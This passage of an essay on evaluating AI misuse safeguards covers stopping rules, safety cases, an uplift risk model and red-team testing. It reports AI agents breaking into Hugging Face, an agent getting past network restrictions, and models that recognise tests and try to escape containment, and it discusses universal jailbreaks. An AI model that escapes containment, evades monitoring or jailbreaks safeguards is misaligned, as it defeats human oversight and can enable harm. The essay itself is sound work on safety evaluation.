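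RAND says society should pay very little for a defence that an opponent can counter cheaply, which is the reasoning behind the cost-exchange ratio.

Repairing a safeguard can cost far more than the engineers' time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models that use tools, which increased those models' computing needs by about 20%. When another agent got past network restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. These were safeguards on training, and a biology classifier would probably be cheaper to fix. But a company that hasn't estimated such costs may be unable to afford to follow its own plan.

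RAND also advises keeping a portfolio of alternatives, some of them only partly developed, in case the current defence fails. For the biology classifier, the company might keep a stricter version ready, along with a way to limit biology answers to verified researchers. Attackers can study an extra layer once it is in use, but they can't practise against a reserve measure they have never met. RAND wants planners to count the cost of keeping a reserve as well.

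### Deciding when to stop relying on it

Before it launches the product, the company should write down what test result would make it stop relying on the classifier. After launch, it will have customers and revenue to protect, and each new jailbreak will look like a small problem that the next fix can solve. For example, it might promise to limit biology answers to verified researchers if testers start finding universal jailbreaks in under 20 hours, or if a known jailbreak still works after 30 days.

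How quickly a company must fix a failing safeguard depends on how quickly an attacker could do harm. Clymer and colleagues allow the company in their example a month to correct a problem. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the settings they chose, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, because novices need time to make use of the help. The company therefore has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

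Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month limit as arbitrary, and they assume in their simulation that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. If someone could cause large-scale harm within days of getting access, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. The British defence ministry's standard, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also requires a body of evidence and limits the claim to a given use in a given environment.

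That work distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help even without safeguards. Once the model can give such help, the developer needs a control case, which must show that the safeguards are good enough. The biology classifier belongs in a control case.

The main claim in Clymer's example is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a stated threshold. It depends on smaller claims: that the requests in the test represent the real project, that the testers are better than the novices, that the model behaves in the test as it does in use, and that the company will correct problems within a month. Critics who reject the main claim have to say which of these smaller claims they doubt, and the company then knows what evidence to look for.

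To get from testers' hours to expected harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model:

Added risk = a × D × (p₁ − p₀)

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The average chance of success is p₁ with the guarded assistant and p₀ without the assistant. If a novice needs t days to reach some chance of success with the unguarded model, and E days to get around the safeguards for the same questions, he needs t + E days with the guarded model. Some people will give up before then.

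The next table illustrates this with invented figures. One set of safeguards doubles the time every question takes. The other can be beaten by a universal jailbreak that takes five days to find and then works for every question.

| Days the person will spend | Share of people | No assistant | Unguarded | Time doubled | Five-day jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
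| 60 | 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 2.7% |
| 120 | 10% | 1% | 8% | 3% | 7.6% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.72% | 2.0% |

Doubling the time removes nearly three quarters of the risk that the unguarded assistant adds. The five-day jailbreak leaves about 86% of that risk, even though five days may sound like a strong test result. A company therefore needs the whole curve for each tester, because the time to the first success doesn't show whether later questions will be harder.

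The uplift model can be no more reliable than its inputs, most of which come from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest using cautious estimates, but warn that very cautious ones could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

Another problem is that the model's baseline is a world in which only the assistant being assessed is missing. If an open-weight model already gives the same help, the baseline p₀ is high and a new assistant adds little risk, however weak its safeguards. Ten companies could each make a sound safety case on this basis while the public remained in danger.

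### OpenAI's proposal for training

Clymer's safety case covers a finished assistant, while OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complications.

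Some of OpenAI's guidelines for training models follow the same steps as a classifier test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would use models from the current training run to attack the environment meant to contain them. They would also track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which work must stop. A serious alert could pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover how a model is used inside the company or released to the public, so following them would not show whether the biology classifier can be trusted.

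In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about their reliance on lists of risks, which can miss risks nobody thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would help with the procedure's fifth step, because blocked attempts show how often a safeguard is needed. Counting only successful attempts would hide a rise in attempts until one got through.

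### Are the testers good enough?

Future attackers may be better than today's testers, because they will have better tools and there will be many more of them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no team, however skilled, can find everything the internet will find after release, so developers should allow for this when they set their thresholds.

A small team of testers can miss a jailbreak that a large crowd of attackers would find. Suppose one person in a thousand could find a particular jailbreak. A team of 20 testers would miss it 98% of the time, but if 10,000 people tried, about ten would find it, and only one of them would have to publish it for others to use it. Clymer and colleagues require their testers to be better on average than individual novices, but that doesn't protect against the best of a large crowd. To address this, they continue the test for as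 long as the product is on sale and let testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks, as attackers would.

Failing to break a safeguard does not prove that it has no weaknesses. If 14% of similar testers could break it in the time allowed, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 20 members of a team would fail. Twenty failures are therefore decent evidence that most such testers would fail, but much weaker evidence about people with more time or a different method.

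OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. A limited release like this can reveal problems that testers miss, as long as early failures do little damage and the company can still withdraw the model.

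### Could testing do harm?

Publishing test results might help attackers. A working jailbreak would, and even a score alone could direct them to the weakest model. But outsiders can't check a claim without knowing how it was tested. Following Kerckhoffs's distinction between the design and the key, a company could publish its procedure, effort curves and usual repair time, but withhold the exact requests and any jailbreak that still works. Keeping the requests secret also prevents developers from designing for the test, as carmakers did with the laboratory emissions schedule.

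This procedure is demanding, but useful measures can still pass it. The company in Clymer's example claims only that risk will stay below the threshold for the next month, not that nobody could ever beat the classifier, and it has to renew that claim as the evidence changes. A safeguard that will probably fail within a year can therefore pass if the company has a realistic plan to replace it.

Testing takes time and money, though. A small developer may not be able to pay skilled testers for months, and delaying a cheap safeguard to perfect its evaluation leaves people unprotected. The standard of evidence should depend on what people will do because they trust the safeguard. If the alternative is no safeguard at all, it makes sense to install the classifier at once, then run the full procedure before relying on it to release a more dangerous model.

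### How close is current practice?

Companies and governments already carry out parts of this procedure. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps. As Clymer and colleagues apply them, a developer states which attacker and harm it is worried about, describes its safeguards, evaluates them before release, evaluates them again after release, and then argues that the evidence is sufficient.

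Testing by skilled people is the strongest part of current practice, as in Anthropic's bounty and AISI's timed attacks. But the published figures mostly show how long successful attacks took, and don't include a curve for every tester or an estimate for novices.

Outside evaluators have less say over what happens after a test, because the company decides whether to release the model. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) was setting up its tests, techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and did not intend its results to label models "safe" or "unsafe". AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that state evaluators can bring in national security expertise that companies lack. This matters for biological weapons, where a company may not know which questions are dangerous.

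There are also rules for stopping, but they tend to leave room for judgement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards prove insufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the release of a model with high biological capability. An outsider can't tell from either phrase how many jailbreaks, found how quickly, would be too many. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for handling severe alerts is more precise, but it governs when to pause an activity, not when to abandon the monitor that raised the alert.

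According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also had its strongest models repeatedly try to escape their containment systems. Its advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may review the decisions. This falls short of independent approval, since everyone involved belongs to the organisation that wants to release the model.

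Competition makes it harder for a company to set a strict stopping rule alone. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Under these standards, developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. If that body requires companies to publish effort curves, repair times and stopping rules in the same form, customers and regulators can compare safeguards without having to break them themselves.
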